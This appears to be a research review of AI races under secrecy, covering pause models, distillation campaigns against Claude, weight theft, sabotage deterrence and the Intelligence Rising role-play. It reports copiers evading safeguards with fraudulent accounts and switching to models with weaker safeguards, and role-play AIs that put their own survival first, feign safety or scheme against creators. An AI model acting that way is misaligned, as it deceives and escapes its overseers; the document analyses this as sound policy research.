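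In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, greater danger makes an agreement easier to keep because a cheating firm would suffer the disaster too. In Gan's game, greater danger can also stop the other country from retaliating, which can weaken the agreement because it depends on the fear of retaliation.

Gan's definition of success may make cheating look too attractive. The game treats a country as having lost its position as soon as its rival overtakes the frozen frontier. Yet in Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out the whole 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the most advanced stage first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster once it restarts. The follower's temporary lead would be decisive only if the follower could use it for something important, such as an attack, while it lasted.

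The example also differs from Plan A in important ways. It pauses when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, whereas Plan A pauses later, when AI reaches the level of top human experts. Gan's follower can also use its normal research programme in secret. Under Plan A, inspectors would watch the known data centres, so a cheating country would have to use chips they had missed. The AI Futures Project's estimate that this would take more than a decade could be too optimistic, but an agreement that actually confined training to audited data centres would give countries much longer to respond than Gan's example does. Limiting the number of new chips would also help, because growth in that number shortens the time to respond.

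Gan's dates show that negotiators can't set an inspection schedule at the start of a five-year pause and keep it throughout if computing power continues to grow. The dates don't show that the pause itself would fail.

### What the models assume about discovery

The models differ in what a competitor fails to see and what it can do once it finds out.

| | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | *Racing to Ruin* | Gan |
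|---|---|---|---|
| What stays hidden | A rival's recent progress | That a rival has stopped | A secret advance during a pause |
| When the other side learns of it | After a fixed lag | After a random delay | After a random delay, perhaps too late |
| Response | Race | Stop | Restart development |
| Cost of monitoring | None | None | Rises with the speed of discovery |
| Competitors | Two equal firms | Two equal firms | A leader and a follower |

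In all of them, any news that a firm or country receives about its rival is true, so there are no false alarms. Real evidence about AI projects is much less reliable.

Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing rule, a firm races forever after any sign of cheating, so a single false alarm could start a race that neither side wanted. If monitoring wrongly reported cheating in 1 per cent of months (an invented figure), there would be a 45 per cent chance of at least one false alarm during a five-year pause. Countries could reduce the risk of such a race by checking each report before acting on it, but the checks would take time. In Gan's main example, a delay of just one month in responding makes cooperation end at month 14.8 instead of month 18.9.

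## How do rivals act on work they cannot see?

In the models of pacing and pausing, a competitor that learns what its rival has been doing can only change the speed of its own work. Real competitors can also spy on the rival, copy its models, hire its staff, sabotage its project or attack it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), an assessment by the consultancy Gladstone AI, describes how China might combine several of these. In this scenario, Chinese intelligence sees that an American company is close to superintelligence, steals what it needs to reproduce the work, and deniably sabotages the company's project. Chinese companies then finish building superintelligence. National security professionals told Harris and Harris that this was a very real possibility.

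In that scenario, China doesn't need to be ahead until the last moment. The scenario is hypothetical and meant as a warning, but there is now a good deal of public evidence about copying.

### Copying a rival through its public model

Most of the public evidence concerns distillation, in which a company trains its own model on answers from a competitor's model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026).

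In February 2026 Anthropic, which doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June the company told US senators and White House officials that operators linked to Alibaba had held another 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. Eastland reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* that Alibaba had no comment.

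Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, extended the accusation to seven Chinese developers.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
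| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count; bought records of other people's exchanges |

The June figure for Alibaba covers 22 April to 5 June and averages about 640,000 exchanges a day, while the September figure averages about 1.6 million. Either the copying sped up or Anthropic got better at recognising it. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much capability a copier gained, because some answers are much more useful for training than others.

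Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, partly from technical records of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping the copying. But on 8 September three American security agencies made a similar accusation and said the Chinese government was likely aware of the activity. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

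China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The complaint about double standards has some merit. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a claim that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. But showing that distillation is common doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts.

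### How does copying change the race?

Copying lets a follower catch up for much less than the leader spent. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that Chinese companies "can never get ahead of us" by distilling American models. This is true of a company that only copies, because it can copy only what a rival has already put on sale. But a company that saves money by copying can spend it on its own research. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems and study new model designs.

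A copier can react quickly to a release. Anthropic reports that when it launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public couldn't use. A leading company that keeps its best model private to prevent copying also makes its progress harder for everyone else to see.

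Hidden copying also makes it harder to judge how good a rival is at research. An analyst who thinks a Chinese company made all its progress independently will overestimate how fast it could advance without access to American models. Anthropic argues that people have wrongly taken such progress as proof that export controls don't work. Anthropic has long supported those controls and so has an interest in making this argument, but the risk of misjudging a rival is real.

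A company that copies a rival's model can give away secrets too. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and so learned about a competitor's unfinished work. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. One request contained the specifications and strategic objectives of a Chinese technology company's flagship AI programme. Others came from someone working with data from a Russian government agency associated with the Defence Ministry.

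### Can companies and governments stop the copying?

Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* doubts that companies can stop rivals from copying their models. A company can block suspicious accounts, but a copier can open new ones or buy records of ordinary customers' exchanges with the model. Defences at one company may also send the copier to another. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

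The defences may have had some effect. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model in November 2026 but missed the date. One anonymous source told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). This is thin evidence, since companies miss release dates for many reasons.

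The American government has responded with a rule, which took effect on 19 November, that aims to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas computing power would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. The rule could slow a company whether or not it copies others.

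Governments can act on suspicion without proving that anyone has broken a rule. In November the Commerce Department blacklisted seven Southeast Asian companies, including an Alibaba subsidiary, because of a risk that they were diverting advanced computing products or might start to. Alibaba said the subsidiary had never diverted controlled chips, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. Restrictions like these can prevent smuggling that investigators would have missed. But a company that expects to be blacklisted anyway has less reason to obey the rules.

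### Stealing weights and methods

Harris and Harris concluded in April 2025 that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. They had interviewed more than 100 people, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals and AI company staff. In an earlier investigation, company insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher mentioned a running joke that their company was "the leading Chinese AI lab".

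Two public cases are less dramatic than insiders' claims about AI espionage. A Chinese hacking group sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, and a former Google engineer took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms. Neither case shows that a foreign state got the weights of a leading model. Intelligence agencies may have better evidence, but readers cannot check the insiders' other claims.

The distillation campaigns are some evidence against regular theft of model weights. If Chinese companies could easily get stolen copies of the best American models, they would have less need to hold 151 million exchanges with Claude. But an intelligence service might not share stolen weights with companies, for fear of revealing its source.

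### How much security would stop a state?

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defined five levels of security, from SL1 to SL5. SL1 protects a model against amateur hackers. SL5 protects it against the most capable state organisations, which have more than 1,000 people and can run operations lasting years, according to AI Frontiers. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, said that an American AI project would need SL5 only if a highly capable adversary with its own AI project, such as China, were trying to steal from it.

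By 2025 most American frontier developers had improved their security somewhat, but Harris and Harris thought the improvements were not enough. One former OpenAI researcher told them the company knew about the danger but would lose the race if it slowed down to deal with it. The researcher admitted this was a guess. If the guess is right, a company's fear of visible rivals makes it more vulnerable to spies.

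The 2026 measures against distillation are a clear improvement, but they protect against customers and would do little against an employee who copied a file or described a method to a friend. Nevo also told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to stop people from extracting the weights of an AI system connected to the internet.

Competitors can legally learn methods by hiring the people who know them, which is why China's secret chipmaking project employed former ASML engineers. Even if a company forbids departing researchers from taking documents, they still remember which experiments failed.

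Stricter vetting could exclude many talented researchers. By one measure, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China, and AI Frontiers warns that the US government might be unable to complete background checks on many of them. Harris and Harris worry that China can put pressure on researchers with family or financial ties there. But a company that turned these researchers away would lose a lot of talent, and some of them might go to work for its Chinese competitors.

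### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states could keep each other from racing by threatening sabotage. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was chief executive of the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

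A state that tries to build superintelligence before anyone else could lose control of the system, putting other states' survival at risk, or keep control and gain enough power to dominate them. Other states would rather disable the project than let it finish. They could use covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. A state that expects this response has little reason to start the project.

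Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they think it would typically lead to extreme escalation. Harris and Harris also expect other states to interfere, but they want any national project to have strong security from the start and to help disrupt similar projects abroad.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that one attraction of MAIM is that mutual deterrence slows down both sides, whereas in an ordinary race, slowing down an opponent is a way to win.

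### Does the threat work if progress is hidden?

A state can't disable a project it doesn't know about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret project is worth 10 to the state attempting it if it succeeds, −5 if it is disabled, and 0 if the state doesn't try. The state will hold back only if it thinks others have more than a two-thirds chance of stopping it. If attacks on AI projects succeed 80 per cent of the time, the others need a chance of more than about 83 per cent of noticing the project in time to deter it.

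Rivals could probably notice a very large data centre being built, but not when a model inside it makes a dangerous advance. A state could threaten to attack any data centre above a certain size, but that threat would cover many ordinary commercial sites. It could instead threaten to attack only when a model reached a certain capability, but then it would need to know what the model could do.

In practice MAIM would require spies, so it depends on the poor security that Harris and Harris want to fix. If companies reached SL5, foreign states would find it much harder to track their progress and harder to sabotage them quietly. *Against racing to AGI* warns that deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

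Under MAIM, a state would have to strike first because of an estimate about a computer program, whereas a nuclear power would retaliate after an attack, which is hard to miss. This difference weakens any defence of MAIM that cites mutual assured destruction, which also relied on missiles and under which nuclear powers avoided war. A defender could better argue that rivals could let inspectors into each other's data centres. Inspections would supply the missing information, but the rivals would then have something close to the verified agreements that MAIM was supposed to do without.

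Covert sabotage may also fail as a deterrent because the victim may not recognize it. Large training runs often fail because of ordinary faults, as Meta found with Llama 3. A company might therefore mistake sabotage for one of these faults, fix it and carry on. It might also blame a country that had done nothing for an ordinary fault, and retaliate. To deter anyone, the saboteur would have to let the victim know about the sabotage, and could then no longer deny it.

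### When does suspicion lead to an attack?

The best-developed theory of how states respond to a rival's hidden work comes from research on nuclear weapons. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models one state that can work on a bomb and another that gets imperfect information about its efforts and progress. Unless they make a deal, the second state watches the programme and attacks only when the bomb seems imminent. The important question in this model is how close the first state is to finishing, whereas in Debs and Monteiro's theory war depends on uncertainty about whether a state has invested in a weapon at all.

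A simplified example, again with invented numbers, shows why waiting can make sense. Suppose an attack would do the observing state 30 units of harm, and a finished bomb in its rival's hands would do it 100. Each month, the programme has a 5 per cent chance of ending without an attack, through a deal or a technical failure. If the state waits a month, it avoids 30 units of harm if the programme ends, but suffers 70 more if the rival finishes first. It should wait while it thinks the monthly chance of completion is below about 2.1 per cent, and attack if it thinks the chance is higher.

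A state that puts a rival's chance of getting a nuclear bomb at 1 per cent when it is really 5 per cent will wait too long and may face a finished bomb. If it overestimates the chance, it will start a war that it would have put off had it known the truth. Both outcomes occur in Bas and Coe's model, and they call them surprise proliferation and "mistaken" preventive war. They report that the historical evidence fits the model's predictions, contrary to earlier studies.

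The same reasoning gives a more worrying result for superintelligence. If the harm from losing the race is set at 1,000 instead of 100, the state in the example should attack once the monthly chance of completion passes about 0.15 per cent. It would then be acting on little more than the project's existence. Governments that believe Hendrycks and colleagues about the stakes would therefore have less patience than Bas and Coe's observer. They would also have worse information, because nobody knows exactly what a finished superintelligence project would look like, and a company's best model may stay private for months.

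An attack might also accomplish less. Bombing a data centre destroys chips, but the developer may have copies of the weights elsewhere, and its researchers would still know the methods. A rival that expected only a short delay would have less reason to attack.

Improved intelligence and sabotage can discourage one state from seeking a bomb and encourage another, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a summary of Bas and Coe's work. They might encourage a state because an observer confident of getting a late warning can let a programme continue, which makes starting one less risky.

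In a later paper, Bas and Coe find that the two states are most likely to make a deal while a programme is still rudimentary, or once the observer believes it is close to success. A late deal has to be more generous because the state with the programme has more to give up. The observer enforces it by threatening immediate conflict instead of sanctions. A state that expects a generous late offer will refuse an early one and keep working. If AI rivals bargain in the same way, a government might exaggerate its project's progress to get a better deal, but provoke an attack instead.

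## How does Intelligence Rising represent secret actions, and what do players do with them?

No government has yet publicly had to decide whether to attack a rival's superintelligence project, so some researchers have asked people to act out such decisions. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams play governments and technology companies competing to build advanced AI. A *facilitator* runs the game as both referee and narrator.

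Shahar Avin had the idea for the game after a three-person role-play about AI in Oxford in 2017 "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page by CSER, the Cambridge research centre where the project began. Early versions had almost no rules. Players chose their actions freely, and the facilitator decided what happened. In 2019 the designers added fixed teams, scores and a standard set of technologies, and during the pandemic they moved the game online. A charity called Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen it since 2022.

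From early on, the designers wanted to learn why teams would keep a research project secret and how rivals would respond if they suspected one (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*).

### What is each team trying to achieve?

In the standard game, two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each team has scores for four resources. *Hard power* is military strength. *Soft power* is influence, which a team can use to shape public opinion, pass laws or attract researchers. *Cyber power* is the ability to hack other teams and to stop them from hacking back. The fourth is money. Each team also has some AI "talent", which stands for researchers, data and chips.

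*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce players to the game, describes two ways to win. A team can get 3 points ahead of every other team in one of the four resources and stay there for a full turn, or it can safely develop *radically transformative AI* (RTAI), the game's most advanced level of AI. RTAI is either an AGI that pursues goals on its own or a broad collection of AI services.

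Everyone loses if a team develops RTAI without enough safety work, or if global stability falls to zero. Stability starts at 7 out of 10. In an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, it is down to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

### How does a turn work?

A turn takes about half an hour and represents two years. The teams negotiate, and then each commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen. A team gets two policy actions, which can be almost anything, from banning chip exports to bribing a scientist. This limits how much a team can attend to, so a government that uses both actions to win an election can't also launch a treaty that turn. Each team also divides its AI talent among research projects.

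Teams can keep a policy action or their research secret. The facilitator then works out the result and doesn't tell the other teams. According to the slides, at least one of the two policy actions must be public.

The facilitator rolls six-sided dice to decide whether actions succeed, and each 5 or 6 counts as a success. In the first version with formal rules, a research project got one die for each unit of talent. If one success is enough, a project with one unit has a 33 per cent chance of working. Three units raise this to 70 per cent and five to 87 per cent, so even a well-resourced team can fail.

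Research follows a *technology tree*, a chart of which discoveries a team needs before it can attempt others. The online version has two branches, one for language and understanding of the world and one for reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error. Each branch has four levels, and the last leads to RTAI. Discoveries along the way change a team's scores. On the slides, for example, automated propaganda adds a point of soft power.

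When a team deploys RTAI, a *safety roll* determines whether the system is safe. Facilitators have some freedom in judging how safe a system is, and they don't all judge it the same way. Often more than one team reaches RTAI on the last turn, and each rolls separately. One unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. If each system had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, there would be a 64 per cent chance that two systems were both safe and a 51 per cent chance that three systems were all safe.

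Facilitators can also use a *defection check* when teams sign a treaty on AI. They privately ask each team whether it will comply with the treaty or try to break it. They also indicate how easy the treaty would be to break, which depends on how much effort the teams put into verification.

### An example of a turn with a secret project

The teams, moves and scores in this example are invented, though players have made similar moves in real games. On the previous turn, all four teams signed a treaty promising not to work on RTAI until they had finished the necessary safety research. The treaty has no inspections.

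| Team | Public action | Secret move |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Offers more visas to AI researchers | None |
| China | Proposes joint safety research | Hacks Alphabet to copy its research |
| Alphabet | Founds a safety institute | Assigns three units of talent to AGI |
| Tencent | Pays for university scholarships | None |

The facilitator privately asks each team whether it will keep to the treaty. Only Alphabet says no. Its secret project has a 70 per cent chance of success with three dice.

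China attacks with a cyber power of 5, and Alphabet defends with 3. Suppose each side rolls one die per point and China gets the research if it rolls more successes than Alphabet. The attack has a 55 per cent chance of working. If the United States lent Alphabet two points of cyber power, the two sides would be equal, but China would still have a 37 per cent chance.

| Result of the turn | Alphabet defends alone | The United States helps |
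|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's project fails | 30% | 30% |
| It succeeds and Alphabet keeps it to itself | 32% | 44% |
| It succeeds and China copies it | 38% | 26% |

If Alphabet defends alone, it is more likely to end the turn sharing its discovery with China than keeping it to itself. Asking for help would use up an action, and the American team would probably want to know what Alphabet was protecting. Alphabet has a good reason not to ask, because it is breaking a treaty its own government signed.

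Suppose both the project and the attack succeed. The facilitator tells Alphabet privately that its research worked, and tells China that it has a copy. The public news for the turn covers only the visas, the proposal, the institute and the scholarships. Alphabet now thinks it is ahead of everyone, and the American team thinks everyone kept the treaty. China knows both are wrong, and can expose Alphabet, race it to deployment or attack again. The players may not find out what happened until the discussion after the game, when the facilitator reveals anything still hidden.

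### How did teams use secrecy in 43 games?

Between September 2020 and July 2024, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher facilitated 43 games. Each then wrote down what had happened repeatedly. Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any games, led a session in which the three compared and grouped what they had written.

The facilitators saw a lot of hacking, mostly by governments but also by companies. Early in games, teams used it to steal or sabotage research. Teams that did secret research often won or lost depending on how well they could hack others and defend against being hacked.

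Players also used older methods of spying. In one example, the Chinese government bribed Chinese citizens working at Western AI companies to reveal secret research.

In most games, most teams used underhand tactics in private while publicly criticising other teams' unethical behaviour. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of the Microsoft team signing a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until all the safety research was complete, then secretly advancing them anyway. Companies talked a lot about safety to governments and each other, but often cut corners on it near the end of the game.

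American companies also hid things from the public with their government's help. Players representing these companies often objected to developing autonomous weapons, but many then did the research secretly in exchange for something from the government.

In the games, American companies hid actions from their government much more often than Chinese companies did. The facilitators say this is because Chinese companies tend to support the state when asked. But most of the games took place in Europe, in the United States or online, and players were more comfortable in Western roles than in Chinese ones. The pattern may therefore reflect players' beliefs about China more than how Chinese companies would behave.

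Technology companies almost always began to race when all research was public, so secrecy wasn't the only cause of racing. This fits the models in which competitors cut corners once they see that they are close. But the facilitators don't say whether companies raced less when they worked in secret, so the games can't show whether secrecy or openness is safer.

### What happened to agreements?

Teams agreed to slow down or to develop RTAI together in only a few games. When facilitators used the defection check, at least one team with a lot of research capacity usually defected.

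A treaty can fail more often than not even if nearly every team that signs it is honest, so this doesn't mean that most teams cheated. If four teams signed a treaty and each independently had a 16 per cent chance of defecting, the chance of at least one defection would be about even. Agreements with many members are therefore worrying when a single cheat can do a lot of damage.

Many agreements also came late. Teams that began negotiating near the end of the game usually ran out of time before finding terms that both governments could accept. Some signed a hasty agreement that another team then broke, which led to cyber attacks or military conflict in the last few minutes.

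The teams could be timing these betrayals partly around the end of the game. A team that cheats on the last turn won't have to negotiate with its victims again, whereas a firm that cheats in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* faces a racing rival afterwards. Real governments rarely know which decision will be their last, though a government that expected superintelligence to settle everything might act as if it knew.

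Verification might have helped, but teams rarely made audits of AI companies a priority. The games therefore provide little evidence about how well a verified treaty would work. The facilitators did find that games went best when teams recognised the danger early, built up trust and eventually signed treaties with rigorous verification. These groups may have been more cooperative from the start, so the treaties may not be the only reason their games went well.

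### Why was theft so dangerous near the end?

Late in the game, one side often had more cyber power while the other had better AI research. The side with more cyber power could then steal the research. These thefts sometimes succeeded even after companies and governments had combined their defences.

Some of these thefts happened while the facilitator was resolving the final turn. A team that had led for most of the game could find that a rival had the same technology. The two sides might then attack each other or start negotiating. Sometimes neither reacted and both went on to make a safety roll, so a theft could lead to two dangerous deployments instead of one.

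A team that was behind could also try to stop the leader instead of copying it. In quite a few games, the runner-up launched an attack to keep the leader from getting RTAI. The runner-up could learn what the leader was doing from published research or spying. Teams used nuclear weapons in a few games. The facilitators say they have become significantly more worried that an AI race could cause a war.

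These attacks are some evidence against relying on threats of sabotage, as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction does. In the game, leaders went ahead and runners-up attacked them. Defenders could reply that the players hadn't made their threats clear beforehand, or that real leaders would fear a real attack more than players fear a simulated one. The facilitators may also have undercounted the leaders who gave up the race because they feared an attack, since those cases would be less memorable than wars.

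### Was hidden cyber power worse than a public military build-up?

A large gap between the American and Chinese sides in either military or cyber power made games less stable. But the facilitators noticed that a military build-up could be less destabilising than a cyber build-up. They suggest this could be because teams have to build up their armies in public but can often increase their cyber power in secret. Many players also seemed to think that hacking broke fewer norms than using troops.

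Visibility would matter partly because a team must keep a 3-point lead for a full turn to win. Rivals that can see it building an army have time to build up their own forces, form an alliance or offer a deal. If the team secretly built its lead in cyber power, rivals may not realise they need to respond. The time rivals have to respond is similar to the response window in Gan's model of a pause.

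Cyber power might cause more trouble than troops even if everyone could see it, because troops can destroy a data centre but are much less useful for quietly copying the research inside. Facilitators could test this by requiring teams in some games to announce every increase in cyber power. The 43 games don't include such a comparison, so secrecy is a plausible but unproven cause.

The facilitators' observation is also about building up an army rather than using it. They found that military conflict never improved a team's prospects at the end of the game. It destroyed data centres and safety research, killed or scattered researchers, and gave everyone a reason to deploy RTAI quickly.

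### Why did no team wait to make its AI safer?

In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy RTAI the option to delay. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players knew a lot about AI safety. If all 43 games had reached this point and were independent, no delays would suggest that fewer than about 7 per cent of such teams would wait.

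The win conditions make waiting unattractive. In an invented example, a team's system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe now and 90 per cent after another turn of safety research. A team that cares only about winning should deploy now unless it thinks the chance of a rival deploying first is below about 22 per cent.

The score treats losing to a safe rival as no better than a disaster, since the team fails to win either way. *Racing to the Precipice* calls this an enmity of 1. If the team instead valued a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, and the rival's system was 70 per cent likely to be safe, it should wait at any risk below about 36 per cent. Real governments presumably give more weight to whether people survive than this scoring rule does.

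In some games, players agreed to pause before anyone reached AGI, which often prevented a catastrophe. They seem to have found it easier to stop together, before AGI was within reach, than to wait alone at the end. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, in which slowing down alone isn't worthwhile.

A journalist watched something similar happen in 2025, after the period of the study. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. With human-level AI close, no team had spent anything on safety that turn. Gruetzemacher, the facilitator, warned them that a catastrophe was only a matter of time unless they worked together. The teams kept racing, and one deployed a system without being sure it was safe, which in the game's story escaped human control and killed everyone.

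### What did the rules decide, and what did the players decide?

Some of the facilitators' findings largely reflect how they designed the game. They deliberately set it up so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. Companies outpaced governments in most games partly because of this design, so the result is weak evidence that the same thing will happen in reality.

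The results on secrecy are a mixture.

| What often happened | What the rules contributed | What the players contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Teams hacked each other | Cyber power is useful for theft and can also win the game by itself | Players also bribed researchers, and they spied in early games that had no formal scores |
| Teams did research in secret | Any team can hide its research | Players decided which projects to hide and from whom |
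| Someone broke a treaty | The facilitator offers each team a private chance to defect | Players accepted the offer, and rarely pushed for audits |
| A late theft changed the game | A single set of dice rolls can transfer years of work on the last turn | The victims had neglected their security |
| Chinese teams acted as one | The game has one Chinese government and one Chinese company | The two teams chose to sit together and plan jointly, though nobody told them to |

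Secrecy probably has too few drawbacks in the game. The published rules don't mention the problems it causes real companies, such as losing researchers who want to publish. A secret policy action uses one of a team's two actions, the same as a public one. Players will therefore presumably hide more projects than a real company would.

The game's speed also affects secrecy. The designers made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, partly to show players that this could happen, and were later surprised by how accurate the pace turned out to be. Each turn covers two years, so a team can start and finish a secret project before anyone else gets another move. Outside the game, a competitor might hear a rumour or notice a new data centre after a few months.

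The treaty findings depend less on the rules than they might seem to. The defection check made it easy for players to cheat and may have given some of them the idea. But the facilitator also made it easy to comply, and the slides don't mention a penalty for doing so. However, the win conditions gave players little reason to comply, since no team wins simply because a treaty holds. A version that rewarded all teams for keeping the world safe until the end would show how much of the cheating came from the win conditions.

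### How reliable is the study?

The three facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote about the results. During play they also made rulings, such as whether a team could nationalise a company and how to interpret unusual actions. Their beliefs about AI races therefore affected both what happened in the games and what they noticed. They talked regularly throughout, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent observers would be. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these problems.

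Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game about the main events and the importance of 11 themes, including espionage and agreements, but they did so for only 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games. They may have been more likely to write up dramatic games.

The article also gives no totals from the forms, only phrases such as "often" and "quite a few games", so readers can't tell whether treaties failed in 60 per cent of cases or 95 per cent. Even the finding that no team delayed deployment relies partly on memory.

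The players were not typical either. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and in at least 25 games they made up more than half of the group. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. Such players can suggest more realistic moves than a random group. But they have also heard many stories about AI races ending badly, and might act them out. If people who worry about AI safety won't wait, that is some reason to doubt that others would. However, the players may have cared less about safety in a game than they do at work.

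Role-play has had some success in predicting decisions. Avin and colleagues cite research in which groups who acted out a conflict predicted what the real parties had done much better than people who only imagined themselves in the parties' place. Researchers could check those predictions because the conflicts had already happened, but nobody can yet check predictions about a race to superintelligence in this way.

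The game is also meant to teach. Gruetzemacher told TIME he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". A facilitator with this aim may make the consequences of mistakes vivid, even without meaning to. TIME adds that the rules reflect the designers' view that very powerful AI is likely to arrive soon and be dangerous.

The study is therefore much better evidence of what can happen than of how often it would happen. It shows that informed people sometimes sign an agreement to limit AI and secretly break it the same afternoon, when all they stand to gain is winning a game. To estimate how much secrecy affects the outcome, facilitators would have to record every secret move and its result, and run otherwise identical games in which only some groups could act in secret.

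## Do other simulations and experiments give the same picture?

Intelligence Rising is one role-play of a race to advanced AI. Other researchers have built role-plays that hide different things, set language models against each other in simulated crises, and paid people to compete in a simple online race.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, runs a tabletop exercise based on its earlier scenario, AI 2027. In that scenario, AI systems become better than the best human researchers at building their own successors, which leads to superhuman AI by the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings, which depend on choices by groups such as the American and Chinese governments, but players of the exercise can reach others.

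In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a game with about a dozen players. One played the US president, another the president's chief of staff, and a third represented everybody who works on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months.

Adler played the AI. A dice roll at the start gave it values that weren't evil but put its own survival above doing right by humanity. In Intelligence Rising, dice also decide whether an AI system is safe, but only when a team deploys it. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a person acts on the AI's values throughout the game, so an unsafe AI can pretend to be safe. The exercise therefore includes what an AI system hides from the company that built it, which Intelligence Rising mostly leaves out.

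Secrets between countries also matter in AI 2027. Contrary Research's *Contrary Sim*, a game inspired by the scenario, has a timeline in which China steals an American model's weights in a two-hour cyberattack in early 2027, and the United States retaliates with cyber operations. Late in the year, people discover that the most advanced AI has been scheming against its creators while appearing to obey them. The writers chose these events, so the timeline is not evidence that such a theft is likely.

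### Secret orders, hidden goals and AI referees

In Contrary Sim, five teams play the United States, China, two AI companies and a group of European and allied governments. Each round, they negotiate in public and then in private before secretly submitting up to three actions. Players see only their own team's scores, so they can bluff about how well they are doing. Each team also has a secret goal, which the game reveals at the end.

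Hidden goals make it harder to interpret a rival's behaviour. A team that breaks an agreement may be trying to win the race or to achieve its secret goal. In Intelligence Rising, players know how their rivals can win, so they can at least guess why someone cheated.

The Endgame, a game for about 40 people by D. Scott Phoenix, has far fewer rules. According to *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, by a game designer who took part in a test, a team could declare that it was releasing a new model or launching a cyberattack, and the game master decided what happened. The United States and China went to war early in the test. Because there were so few limits on what teams could do, the war reflects the game master's rulings as much as the players' choices.

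The designer wants a new version to limit what each team can afford. The designer also wants it to keep the AI's true capability private, because a dangerous AI would probably take people by surprise.

Contrary Sim's game master is a language model that reads every team's secret actions, then writes a public account of the round and private feedback for each team. The public account could give a secret away. If one team secretly copies another's research, for example, even a vague reference to "recent security failures" could warn the victim. A human facilitator can also reveal a secret by accident, but can notice a player's reaction and correct the mistake.

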